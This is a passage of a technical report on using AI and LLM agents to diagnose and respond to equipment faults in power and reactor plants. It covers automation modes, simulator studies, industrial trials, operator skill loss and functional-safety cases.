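Starting the standby pump is by far the cheapest response. With these costs, it is better than watching if the chance of a failing bearing is above about 1.3%. If the standby pump is unavailable, the next choice is a runback, which is better than watching only if that chance is above about 13%. Software can therefore start the standby pump on a fairly weak diagnosis, but it needs a stronger one to cut the unit's output. This calculation should not include danger to people, which the fixed limits should deal with before anyone compares costs.

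### Three modes of automation

In advisory mode, the software recommends a response and a person carries out every action. In approval mode, the software prepares the action and carries it out only after a person agrees. In bounded automatic mode, the software acts without approval, within limits it cannot change. For the pump, those limits might allow the software to start the standby pump and transfer the load to it, but not to trip the unit. They might also require it to call the operator if two temperature sensors on the bearing give conflicting readings.

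The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a different scale. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for 2023 to 2027, sets out "notional" levels of autonomy for nuclear plants, from level 0 (no AI) to level 4 (fully autonomous). At level 1, AI offers insight that does not affect plant safety or control. The three modes correspond roughly to the higher levels:

| Mode | Who decides | Who carries out the action | Nearest NRC level |
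|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Operator | Operator | 2, where a person vets and carries out recommendations |
| Approval | Operator | Software | Between 2 and 3 |
| Bounded automatic | Software, within limits | Software | 3 if a person supervises, 4 if nobody does |

The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation. A protection system that trips a reactor at a set limit is automated, because people wrote the rule. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when it acts and what it does. Software that uses a learned model to detect the hot bearing, then runs a start sequence that engineers wrote, has elements of both.

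The modes differ most in speed. The table shows how long each might take to move the load to the standby pump.

| Step | Advisory | Approval | Bounded automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| List actions, predict effects and check limits | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Operator reads and decides | 3 min | 2 min | None |
| Start the standby pump and transfer the load | 4 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| **Total until the hot pump is unloaded** | **8 min** | **5 min** | **3 min** |
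| Confirm the result | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |

If the bearing heats up by 1 °C a minute, all three modes unload the pump well before the bearing reaches 105 °C, the limit at which the protection system trips the pump. At 3 °C a minute, the bearing reaches the limit after five minutes. Bounded automatic mode finishes two minutes before that, approval mode finishes just as the pump trips, and in advisory mode the operator is still starting the standby pump. At 10 °C a minute, the protection system trips the pump after 90 seconds, before any of the modes can help.

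The other responses follow the same pattern. If the standby pump fails to start, software in advisory mode recommends a runback. In approval mode, it prepares the runback and waits for approval. In bounded automatic mode, it carries out the runback only if its limits allow it to cut output.

### A second agent to check the first

Some designs use several LLM agents so that one can check another's plan before it reaches the equipment. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, built a system in which an action agent proposes a move, a simulation predicts the result, and a validation agent accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, another agent sends feedback on what went wrong and prompts the action agent to try again. If the action agent doesn't produce an acceptable move within a set number of attempts, a fixed fallback program or a human operator takes over.

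In their first test, LLMs had to find a permitted route from a fault state to normal operation on maps of up to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five corrections. A small Llama model did so on only 30% of the largest maps, often because it repeated a route the checker had already rejected. An ordinary route-finding algorithm would solve all of these maps, so the test is better evidence of how LLMs respond to correction than of whether the task needs them.

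In the second test, LLMs controlled two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan to imitate a fault. GPT-3.5 controlled the heaters' average temperature with a mean error of about 1.0 °C, compared with about 0.8 °C for a conventional controller. On a simulated copy of the heaters, the conventional controller's error was a third as large as the LLM's. The LLMs also made basic physics errors. In one example, an LLM's temperature forecast was 3.3 °C too high after 30 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that LLMs should begin as advisers in real plants.

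A checker is most useful when it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the agent it checks. Two copies of one LLM that read the same faulty sensor will probably agree. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that uses LLMs mainly to plan a recovery and choose the actions. A simulator predicts the result, and conventional code checks that prediction against interlocks, operating limits and the speed at which valves and pumps can move.

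The design was tested on two simulated systems: a mixing unit with four tanks and a chemical reactor with three ordinary control loops. In every run, the software already had the correct diagnosis.

| Successful runs | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, all five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Mixing unit, degraded pump only | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit, faulty sensor only | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
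| Reactor, all three faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed only | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, a run took about 33 seconds on the mixing unit and 52 seconds on the reactor. Either would be fast enough for the bearing that heats up by 1 °C a minute.

GPT-4o-mini always switched on the pumps and valves that the mixing unit needed. Its errors there were taking the wrong route or switching on extra equipment. When the main pump was degraded, it often chose the right alternative but started the degraded pump too. A similar error at the boiler would be to start the standby pump and also speed up the one with the hot bearing. A test that checks only whether the software took the necessary actions would miss this error. Both models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may make fewer such errors.

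In the reactor results, a run counts as a failure if the fixed fallback had to take over, even if the reactor stayed safe. A more serious limitation is that the simulator can test responses only to faults that engineers have already modelled. If the software misdiagnoses the fault, an action may pass the simulation but make the real fault worse.

### Korean agents on reactor simulators

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has tested LLM agents that carry out control actions on nuclear reactor simulators. *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* (Han, Yu and Kim, 2025) describes a version of approval mode built for a small reactor. When a reading crosses a fixed threshold, a planner based on GPT-4o summarises the problem and proposes steps, including their risks and how to reverse them. The planner cannot issue commands. An approval router,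 also an LLM, classifies the operator's reply as approval, refusal or a question. After approval, a separate worker agent sends the commands.

In one scenario, the researchers lowered a control rod to 69 steps and the agent had to return it to 80. In the other, they raised the reactor's power to 102% and the agent had to bring it down to about 90%. The agent succeeded in all ten runs of each scenario and never acted before approval. However, both problems have an obvious remedy, and ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

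The test also had no separate stage to reread the values after an action and judge whether it had worked. The agent's plan describes how to verify the result, but a plant would need this separate check too. The agent may also delay or miss new alerts while it is acting, which would be a serious weakness in an alarm flood.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a much longer task in *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*. Their agents had to trip a simulated reactor and restart it, which took 26 steps and 66 separate actions. The researchers compared a single GPT-4o agent with a team in which a planner wrote the steps, a leader approved or rejected them, and an executor carried them out. The leader was also an LLM, so no person approved the plans.

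Over 100 trials each, the team's completion rate was 78.46% and the single agent's was 66.12%. The paper defines completion rate as the percentage of trials that succeeded, but 100 trials can only give whole percentages. The figures may instead be the average share of the procedure that the agents completed. In either case, the checker helped, but the agents were still far too unreliable to restart a real reactor. The team and the single agent each took roughly 220 seconds, but the team's LLM calls cost 59% more.

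Most failures came in the second half of the procedure, when the reactor was restarting and raising power. The single agent tended to lose track of constraints it had retrieved earlier. The team's leader caught bad proposals, but sometimes the planner could not produce an acceptable one within the allowed attempts, and the restart stalled.

### Optimising a healthy plant

The best evidence from real plants comes from software that keeps healthy equipment running efficiently. A prominent example is T-Point 2, a 566 MW combined-cycle plant at Takasago in Japan, where Mitsubishi Power tests new equipment. The company has sold the plant's power commercially since July 2020. Its *Inside the World's Smartest Power Plant* (2021) described more than 20 digital tools being tested there as a step towards autonomous operation of the entire plant.

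The company has achieved part of that aim. Mitsubishi Power's *TOMONI Smarter* describes AI that adjusts the turbine's cooling air and controls combustion dynamics, the pressure fluctuations inside the combustors. Staff can also run the plant from a separate control centre, and *Overview and Validation Status of T-Point 2 Demonstration Facility Gas Turbines* describes a long-term trial of this arrangement, but a person still operates the plant. The company calls the project a "continuing journey" and lists automatic corrective action among the abilities of a future plant. It does not claim that T-Point 2 as a whole runs autonomously.

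Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has gone further by letting its agents directly control one section of Aramco's Fadhili gas-processing plant in Saudi Arabia. The section uses a solvent called amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas, and steam to clean the amine for reuse. The plant does not generate power for the grid, but the task resembles boiler control because both involve steam and interacting control loops. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns which earn the highest score.

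According to Yokogawa (2025), engineers first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. They then introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core of the process. The agents work through the plant's existing control system. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact.

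In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, power use fell by about 5%, and there were far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and Yokogawa did not say how long the comparison lasted or how it allowed for changes in the incoming gas. Yokogawa says its agents can handle some situations they have not encountered before, but it does not report testing them during an equipment failure.

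Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how researchers in Idaho smoothed out small power variations in a low-power reactor in Indiana by moving an auxiliary control rod. They first used an ordinary control loop, then reinforcement learning. The reactor's own safety systems could override every command.

Such results, including thousands of hours of efficient steam use at Fadhili, are weak evidence of how the software would respond to a fault, such as a pump losing half its flow. An optimiser makes small adjustments to equipment that behaves much as it did in the training data, and it can soon correct a bad adjustment. A fault changes how the equipment behaves, often in ways the training data did not cover, and the response may be a single large action such as a runback.

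China Huaneng, a state-owned generating company, reports the most ambitious automation at fossil-fuelled plants. Its gas-fired station in Shanghai can start up, connect to the grid, change load and shut down without human intervention, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). These are normal operations, and the report does not mention faults.

A later Huaneng test comes closer to automated fault response. Seetao's *China's million kilowatt coal-fired power units make a new leap forward* (2026) reports that a 1,000 MW coal unit at Zhengning ran unmanned for 168 hours. The control system can reportedly identify and deal with more than 20 kinds of equipment problem, including blockages, coal supply interruptions and overheating. Seetao does not say how many of these problems occurred during the test, or how the system responded. If none occurred, the test would show that the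 automatic controls were stable, but not whether the fault responses work.

### How an action can fail after a correct diagnosis

A plan may be out of date by the time the software carries it out. In Vyas and Mercangöz's heater test, the LLM agents took an average of 34 seconds to settle on an action for the real heaters, compared with 12 seconds for the simulated ones. The simulation paused while the agents worked, but the real heaters kept running on the previous command, so their temperatures no longer matched the figures the agents had started with. This mismatch led to more rounds of correction.

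Waiting for approval adds to the delay, so an operator may approve a pump start several minutes after the software checked that the pump was available. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks added between approval and execution in another Korean reactor agent. One uses live plant data to check that the step is still possible, and the other uses fixed rules and an LLM to check that it is still safe. If a step fails a check, the software replaces it or adds a preparatory step, then asks for approval again. The researchers demonstrated this in three scenarios but reported no success rates. A simpler safeguard is to make each approval expire after a few minutes or when the unit's load changes.

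Two controllers can also work against each other. If the software slows the hot pump to protect its bearing, the boiler's water level falls, and the ordinary level control speeds the pump up again. The two can keep reversing each other's commands until the level swings far enough to trip the unit. Engineers can avoid this by letting the software change only the targets of the existing control loops, as Vyas, Gill and colleagues did in the reactor test. Their software also ignores the temporary disturbance expected from its own action, unless a reading passes a hard safety limit. Otherwise, it could treat the disturbance as a new fault and respond to it.

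Some actions hide the symptom and leave the fault in place. Slowing the pump cools the bearing and may clear the alarm, but the bearing is still damaged and will overheat when the load rises again. In the simulated reactor, deposits gradually reduced the cooling system's ability to remove heat. The temperature control loop compensated by opening the cooling valve further, until it was fully open and the temperature passed its safety threshold. The valve's position was therefore an early sign of the fault. The software eventually restored control by reducing the flow of chemicals into the reactor, which also reduced production, but the deposits remained. A fault record should stay open after such an action until someone has inspected the equipment.

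Finally, a sequence may stop halfway. This is more likely in long sequences because each action adds a chance of failure. If each of the 66 actions in the Korean restart had an independent 99% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about 52% of the time (0.99⁶⁶). For a 95% chance of completing it, each action would have to succeed about 99.92% of the time.

The order of the steps determines how dangerous an interruption is. If the software slows the hot pump first and the standby pump then fails to start, the boiler is short of water. If it waits until the standby pump is delivering water before slowing the hot pump, it can stop at any point and the boiler will still have enough. Some actions have no safe stopping point and cannot be undone. Once the software has tripped a unit, cancelling the command does not bring it back, and the operators have to do a full restart.

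## How operators' work changes

When an automated sequence stops halfway, an operator has to work out which steps the software completed, what state the plant is in and how to finish the job, sometimes within minutes. Before AI, operators who took over from failing equipment had usually spent hours adjusting the plant themselves, but as software does more of the routine work, they will increasingly have spent those hours watching.

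### A shift before and after

On a conventional shift, an operator scans the screens for drifting readings, answers alarms, changes control targets, asks colleagues to check equipment and keeps a log. Much of this is dull, but it teaches the operator what is happening in the plant that day, for example that one pump is running warm or that a technician has just recalibrated a meter.

| Work | Conventional shift | Shift with AI diagnosis and response |
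|---|---|---|
| Looking for trouble | Operator scans screens and trends | Operator reads warnings that the software has ranked |
| Dealing with a hot pump bearing | Operator compares readings, has someone check the pump, and starts the standby | Operator judges a recommendation, or checks that an automatic transfer worked |
| Keeping records | Operator writes the log | Operator corrects a draft |
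| Handling a fault beyond the software | Operator continues from what they were already doing | Operator first finds out what the software has done |

Operators need much the same knowledge to judge a plan as to make one. In approval mode, the operator of the boiler with the hot pump bearing might have two minutes to accept or reject the transfer to the standby pump. Operators who have followed the pump all morning can use that time to look for a mistake, but otherwise they can read the plan with little chance of checking it.

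Few plants have gone this far. At an energy conference in March 2026, Cody Falcon of ABB estimated that about 80% of the company's customers were at level 1 or 2 on its autonomy scale, according to the trade magazine POWER. The scale runs from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (no staff). Falcon thought the main obstacle was trust, because operators are slow to give up control.

### Fewer tasks and fewer people

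China Energy, a state-owned energy group, reports a much larger change at one of its plants. Zhang Yansheng, the director of its information technology department, told a press conference that daily manual tasks at a large coal-fired plant had fallen by 91.8%, according to the news service ECNS. The group has launched 41 AI agents for power generation. ECNS does not name the plant, explain what counted as a task or mention any change in staff numbers.

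What the company counted matters because tasks vary so much in length. Suppose a plant's staff do 1,000 tasks a day, of which 918 are ten-second meter readings and 82 are five-minute jobs. Automating every reading would cut the number of tasks by 91.8%, but the total time spent by only 27%. The staff would still have to do all 82 longer jobs, which probably need the most thought.

Many experienced operators may leave whether or not their plants adopt AI. Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric told the same conference that roughly 40% of plant operators will retire by the end of the decade. POWER gives no source for this forecast, and Schneider Electric sells automation products meant to solve the problem. But managers at the US generating company NRG Energy also described an ageing workforce, and they think the country needs 20 new gas plants a year instead of one or two. Without an AI adviser,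 some plants will realistically have to rely on inexperienced operators working unaided.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, but the operator now gets less practice.

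Control skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings.

Operators' knowledge of the plant also depends on use. Bainbridge feared that the operators of the time were relying on skills learned under manual control, and that later generations would never acquire them. The same could happen with diagnosis if operators who learned to find faults themselves retire and their successors have always had software to do it.

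Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the plant's current state. Operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a manually controlled process to get a feel for it. They don't have that time when they must take back control at an alarm, without notice.

Monitoring is hard to sustain. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it considers more data and decides faster than a person, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

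Automatic control can also hide a fault, as it did with the gas turbine leak, sometimes until the fault is too large to control. *Ironies of Automation* therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. However, the paper argues mainly from earlier studies and does not measure how much worse operators become.

### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work at one stage or also took on a later stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and the outcome. A positive value means the outcome rises with more automation.

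| Outcome | Overall correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | 0.031 |

The pattern fits the 1983 argument. People did better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to do the task themselves. But the evidence for harm is much weaker than the evidence for benefit. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Under the stricter two-tailed test, only the benefit would pass the usual 0.05 threshold.

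The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In a power plant, this means moving from explaining an alarm to recommending a response. Software in advisory mode can recommend responses, so it may pose this risk even though a person still carries out every action.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared software that points out possible problems with software that resolves them. They asked 204 students to prevent collisions in simulated air traffic. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to notice and resolve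 themselves.

Students whose software only highlighted aircraft resolved the conflicts it missed faster than the other group. Both groups faced the same failures, which makes this a good test of how people take over from automation, although controlling air traffic is very different from running a boiler. In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them.

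Professional operators may cope better. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same prediction with expert operators on a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study was not a proper test. The 18 earlier experiments cannot settle the dispute because they contained little evidence from professionals in complex workplaces.

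Short experiments also cannot test whether skills fade over months or years. The students in the air traffic study used the automation for 90 minutes, which is long enough for attention to drift but too short for an experienced plant operator to lose skills.

### AI advice in a simulated control room

The most relevant experiments with AI advice used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Its operators face work similar to that of power plant operators, with 80 possible alarms, failing control loops and a reactor that can overheat. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students. All had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had a box of AI suggestions.

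The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning. The probabilistic model identified the fault and recommended a range for a setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The reinforcement learning model chose an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the recommended range, the operator saw only the range. The box could also show a fault before the alarm sounded, which probably explains part of the gain in speed.

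The table gives the average time from the start of the fault until the participant switched the affected control to manual.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s |
| Cooling control fails, causing an alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s |

The first two improvements are large and statistically significant, but the third could be due to chance. Results also varied widely among participants. For the pressure fault, the standard deviation was 131 seconds with AI and 46 seconds without it, so some participants with AI were still slow.

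The cooling fault was the hardest because participants could not repair it from the control room. They had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator fixed it. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines response time for this fault as how long the participant kept the temperature under control, so a longer time is better. If the 2024 paper used the same definition, the AI group did somewhat worse, averaging 680 seconds against 788, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

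Amazu and colleagues compared four levels of support among 92 participants. The first group had no extra support. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had AI advice. Adding AI advice made participants faster on the two simpler faults and reduced the number of alarms, but it did not significantly reduce the share who failed to control the fault in any scenario.

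Alarm prioritisation, which requires no machine learning, significantly reduced failures during the alarm flood (p = 0.034). Participants with prioritised alarms also kept the reactor under control for longer than those without. The researchers made 31 comparisons between the two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, both results favour prioritisation, and a plant could introduce it before buying an AI adviser.

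The AI's effect on awareness of the plant is less clear. Mietkiewicz and colleagues questioned participants about the plant during each scenario, and those with AI scored significantly lower. But the two groups did not differ significantly when they rated their own awareness afterwards. People may therefore lose track of the plant without realising it, which would make them poor judges of whether they are ready to take over.

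*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) concluded the opposite, that the AI improved awareness. The study analysed 47 participants on the same simulator and averaged each person's results across the scenarios. The papers on this simulator share researchers, tasks and apparently many participants, so they are not independent experiments.

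Evidence on workload is also mixed. On the standard questionnaire in the 2024 experiment, participants with AI support reported less frustration, but overall workload did not differ significantly. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) found that participants with AI support had smaller pupils, a sign of lower mental effort. Heart rate and skin measurements showed no significant difference. The pupil analysis treated several runs by the same person as separate observations, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

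None of these formaldehyde experiments deliberately gave participants wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended setting as the best possible one and measured how far each participant departed from it, so someone who accepted every suggestion without thinking would get a perfect score. Larger departures were associated with worse outcomes, which makes sense if the advice was good.

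In an earlier nuclear study described by Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students used software to find the right procedure for an abnormal event, and made 25% fewer errors in 25% less time. In another, which tested a system for the first response to an emergency, automation cut the number of tasks by 95%. Neither study measured awareness, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out, so the results do not show how well the operators would have coped if the software had failed.

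### Relying on software too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting advice without enough checking. It is hard to avoid when the advice is nearly always right, because checking rarely finds an error. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring good advice, often after too many false warnings. An operator who tries to avoid one can easily end up doing the other.

If an AI gives 200 recommendations in a year and ten are wrong, an operator who accepts all of them will make ten mistakes. A more careful operator who rejects five of the wrong recommendations but also six of the right ones will make 11. The review may still be worthwhile if the five wrong recommendations it stopped would have tripped the unit and the six mistaken rejections only caused delays. An owner needs to know how serious each mistake is as well as how often the operator disagrees with the software.

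False warnings push operators towards under-reliance. The detector in the earlier calculation produced about 21 false warnings for each fault it caught. If each warning takes 15 minutes to investigate, operators will spend about five and a half hours investigating warnings for each fault they find. If they ignore half the warnings at random, they will act on fewer than half of the plant's faults, although the detector still catches 95%.

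*Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear operators, warns that frequent false alarms can cause people to overlook critical ones. Judging which alarms are real also takes more effort, which adds to operators' stress. A new warning system that produces frequent false alarms can therefore make the existing alarms less effective without changing them.

Under-reliance can also cancel the benefit of good advice. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance fell with computer help because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Manual control did at least give those operators practice.

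How much people rely on automation also depends on how busy they are. In another early study that Bainbridge cites, people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. In a power plant, the same habit would give operators little practice on quiet shifts and deprive them of help during an alarm flood.

### Why unaided operators are not a safe standard

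Operators can also struggle without AI, so it would be unfair to compare an operator who relies on AI with an ideal one who understands everything. The Milford Haven operators had no AI to mislead them and still lost control. In the formaldehyde simulator, participants found the alarm flood hard with or without AI.

Automation can give people time to think. Bainbridge describes research in which pilots using an autopilot planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. They planned less far ahead when the difficulty came from outside conditions that the autopilot was handling. Similarly, software that holds the boiler level steady could free an operator to find out why a pump failed, but the operator may stop thinking about the level.

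Software can also preserve some of what retiring staff know. Fault histories, engineers' explanations and checks that worked in the past can help a new operator who has no experienced colleague on the shift. A supplier told POWER that AI already suggests missing tasks to less experienced staff who plan outages at US nuclear plants, and that these outages can involve 15,000 activities. Planners usually have time to check such suggestions.

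A novice who gets good advice from software may perform better today but learn less. If the software says "open the standby pump's valve", the novice learns what to do in that case but not how to tell a failing pump from a faulty meter. Bainbridge similarly argues that people who follow instructions of any kind get no practice in solving the problem. Software that asks for the operator's diagnosis before giving advice would be slower but would probably teach more.

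### Which remedies have evidence

Of the changes tested in the formaldehyde simulator, alarm prioritisation has the best evidence for reducing errors during an alarm flood. It helps operators handle too much information but does little to preserve their skills.

Displays can show operators what the automation is doing and why. For the hot bearing, a useful display would include both temperature readings, the trend, the state of the standby pump and any evidence against the diagnosis. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that such transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components, but they did not find the same benefit when it took over the steps of a procedure. An AI agent that starts one pump, slows another and checks the result is closer to carrying out a procedure, so a clear display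 may not be enough.

Some evidence also supports keeping people involved in choosing what action to take. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes work by Kaber and Endsley, who found that people performed best with low to intermediate automation. In one of the better arrangements, the person and the computer shared the monitoring and planning, and the person made the final decision. The 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included research by the same pair, so this finding should not count as separate confirmation.

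To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, but did not test either. With diagnostic software, a plant could hide the AI's answer on some non-urgent alarms until the operator has recorded a diagnosis. This would keep the operator in practice and let the plant continually compare its staff's diagnoses with the software's. It would not suit a fast-developing fault, such as a bearing heating up by 3 °C a minute.

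Simulator drills should include cases where the AI gives wrong advice as well as cases where it gives none. In one drill, the AI might recommend cutting the unit's output because a drifting sensor makes a healthy bearing look hot, while a second sensor reads normally. In another, the AI might be right about an unfamiliar fault, so that operators do not learn to reject all its advice. The air traffic study shows that researchers can build repeatable failures into such a test, but it did not examine whether practice helps people handle them better.

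These drills belong in a simulator. Bainbridge warns that making a working system fail more often, just to keep operators alert, would teach them to distrust it. Simulators can only reproduce faults that someone has thought of, so training also has to cover general methods, such as looking for an independent measurement, along with responses to specific faults.

Some researchers hope that software can recognise when an operator is struggling and offer more help. Amazu and colleagues cite a study at the Halden research facility in Norway that classified workload from control-room records and speech. The classifications were right about 61% of the time for crews and 72% for single operators, which is too unreliable a basis for deciding who should control a plant. Measures of trust are also hard to interpret. Griffiths and colleagues found that people resolved more of the missed conflicts when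 their trust was higher than usual, but in an earlier study higher trust had made people slower to take over.

A plant staffed for takeover has enough people to respond when automation fails, even if they have little to do on a normal day. One operator may easily supervise three units that are running normally but be unable to restart two of them at once. Calling a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has kept in practice. The experiments on the formaldehyde plant tested individuals and did not examine how many operators a plant needs. An owner could test this in a simulator before cutting staff, by making the automation fail on several units at once and recording how many one person can bring to a safe state.

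## What must be shown before the system may act

Even in a well-staffed control room, operators cannot undo an action that damages the plant within seconds, so an owner needs a safety case before letting software act without approval. A safety case sets out a claim, the ways it could be false, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work. Engineers should write a separate one for each function, because "the AI is safe" is too vague to test.

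### One function and three hazards

For example, a plant owner may want the software to respond to an overheating bearing in a boiler's feedwater pump by starting the standby pump and transferring the load to it, or by ordering a runback if the standby pump delivers no water. The safety claim could be that allowing these two actions when the unit is above half load and its pump sensors are working makes a dangerous loss of boiler water no more likely than it is now.

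The plant already has a protection system that trips the pump if the bearing reaches 105 °C. In this example, fixed logic in the DCS then runs the unit back. The software could make matters worse by acting wrongly, failing to act or acting too late.

| Hazard | Example | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The software slows the hot pump before the standby pump delivers water | An interlock blocks the slowdown until a separate flow meter confirms the flow | Engineers send the forbidden command at several loads and check that the interlock blocks it |
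| Wrong action | A drifting sensor leads to a needless runback | A second bearing sensor must agree | Months of live data on which the software's decisions have no effect |
| Missed action | The software blames the sensor when the bearing is failing | The existing pump trip and runback | Regular tests of both |
| Late action | The pump trips halfway through the transfer | A temperature above which the software may not start a transfer | Timing tests on the plant's own control computers during a simulated alarm flood |

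The temperature by which the software must act depends on how fast the fault develops. If the transfer takes two minutes and the bearing is heating up by 3 °C a minute, the bearing will gain 6 °C during the transfer. To keep it from exceeding 105 °C, the software must start the transfer by 99 °C, or earlier if engineers want a margin.

The case for letting software act depends more on how rarely it acts wrongly than on how many faults it catches, because a wrong action creates a danger that did not exist before. If the software fails to act when it should, the plant is roughly where it would be without the software, as long as the operators are still watching the equipment.

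### How much risk a safeguard removes

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, and its third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), is forthcoming. A related standard, IEC 61511, covers the process industries, including non-nuclear power generation. Lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU (2024) divide a typical safety function into sensors, a logic unit and a device that acts, such as a shutdown valve. A hazard analysis determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that each function must meet.

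For a function that the plant rarely needs, the safety integrity level (SIL) sets a maximum average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
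| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For a single piece of hardware, engineers can estimate the PFD as

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. A relay with one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours) has a PFD of about 0.0044, or 1 in 230, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing it twice as often halves the PFD.

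This formula assumes that parts fail at random times and that the next test finds the failure. Unlike a relay that wears out, a learned model gives wrong answers for certain combinations of readings from the day engineers install it, and repeating the same test every year will not find these errors. IEC 61508 calls such faults systematic and deals with them mainly through requirements on how people specify, write and check the software. Those requirements are hard to apply when the behaviour comes from training data.

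Under IEC 61511, an owner can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from a protective function in a control system that does not itself meet the standard, however good its record. The owner also cannot assume that such a control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Software that acts through the distributed control system (DCS) should get no more safety credit than the DCS does.

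The software can also change the risk without touching the protection system, because it changes how often the plant needs protection:

dangerous events per year = demands per year × PFD

Suppose low boiler water places a demand on the protection system once every two years, and the system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.002. A dangerous event will occur about once in 1,000 years (0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 a year). If wrong actions by the software cause one extra demand a year, the risk triples to 0.003 a year. If the software instead prevents four-fifths of the existing demands and adds one every 20 years, the risk falls to 0.0003 a year. The claim about the pump therefore holds only if the software prevents at least as many demands as it causes.

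### Why testing alone is not enough

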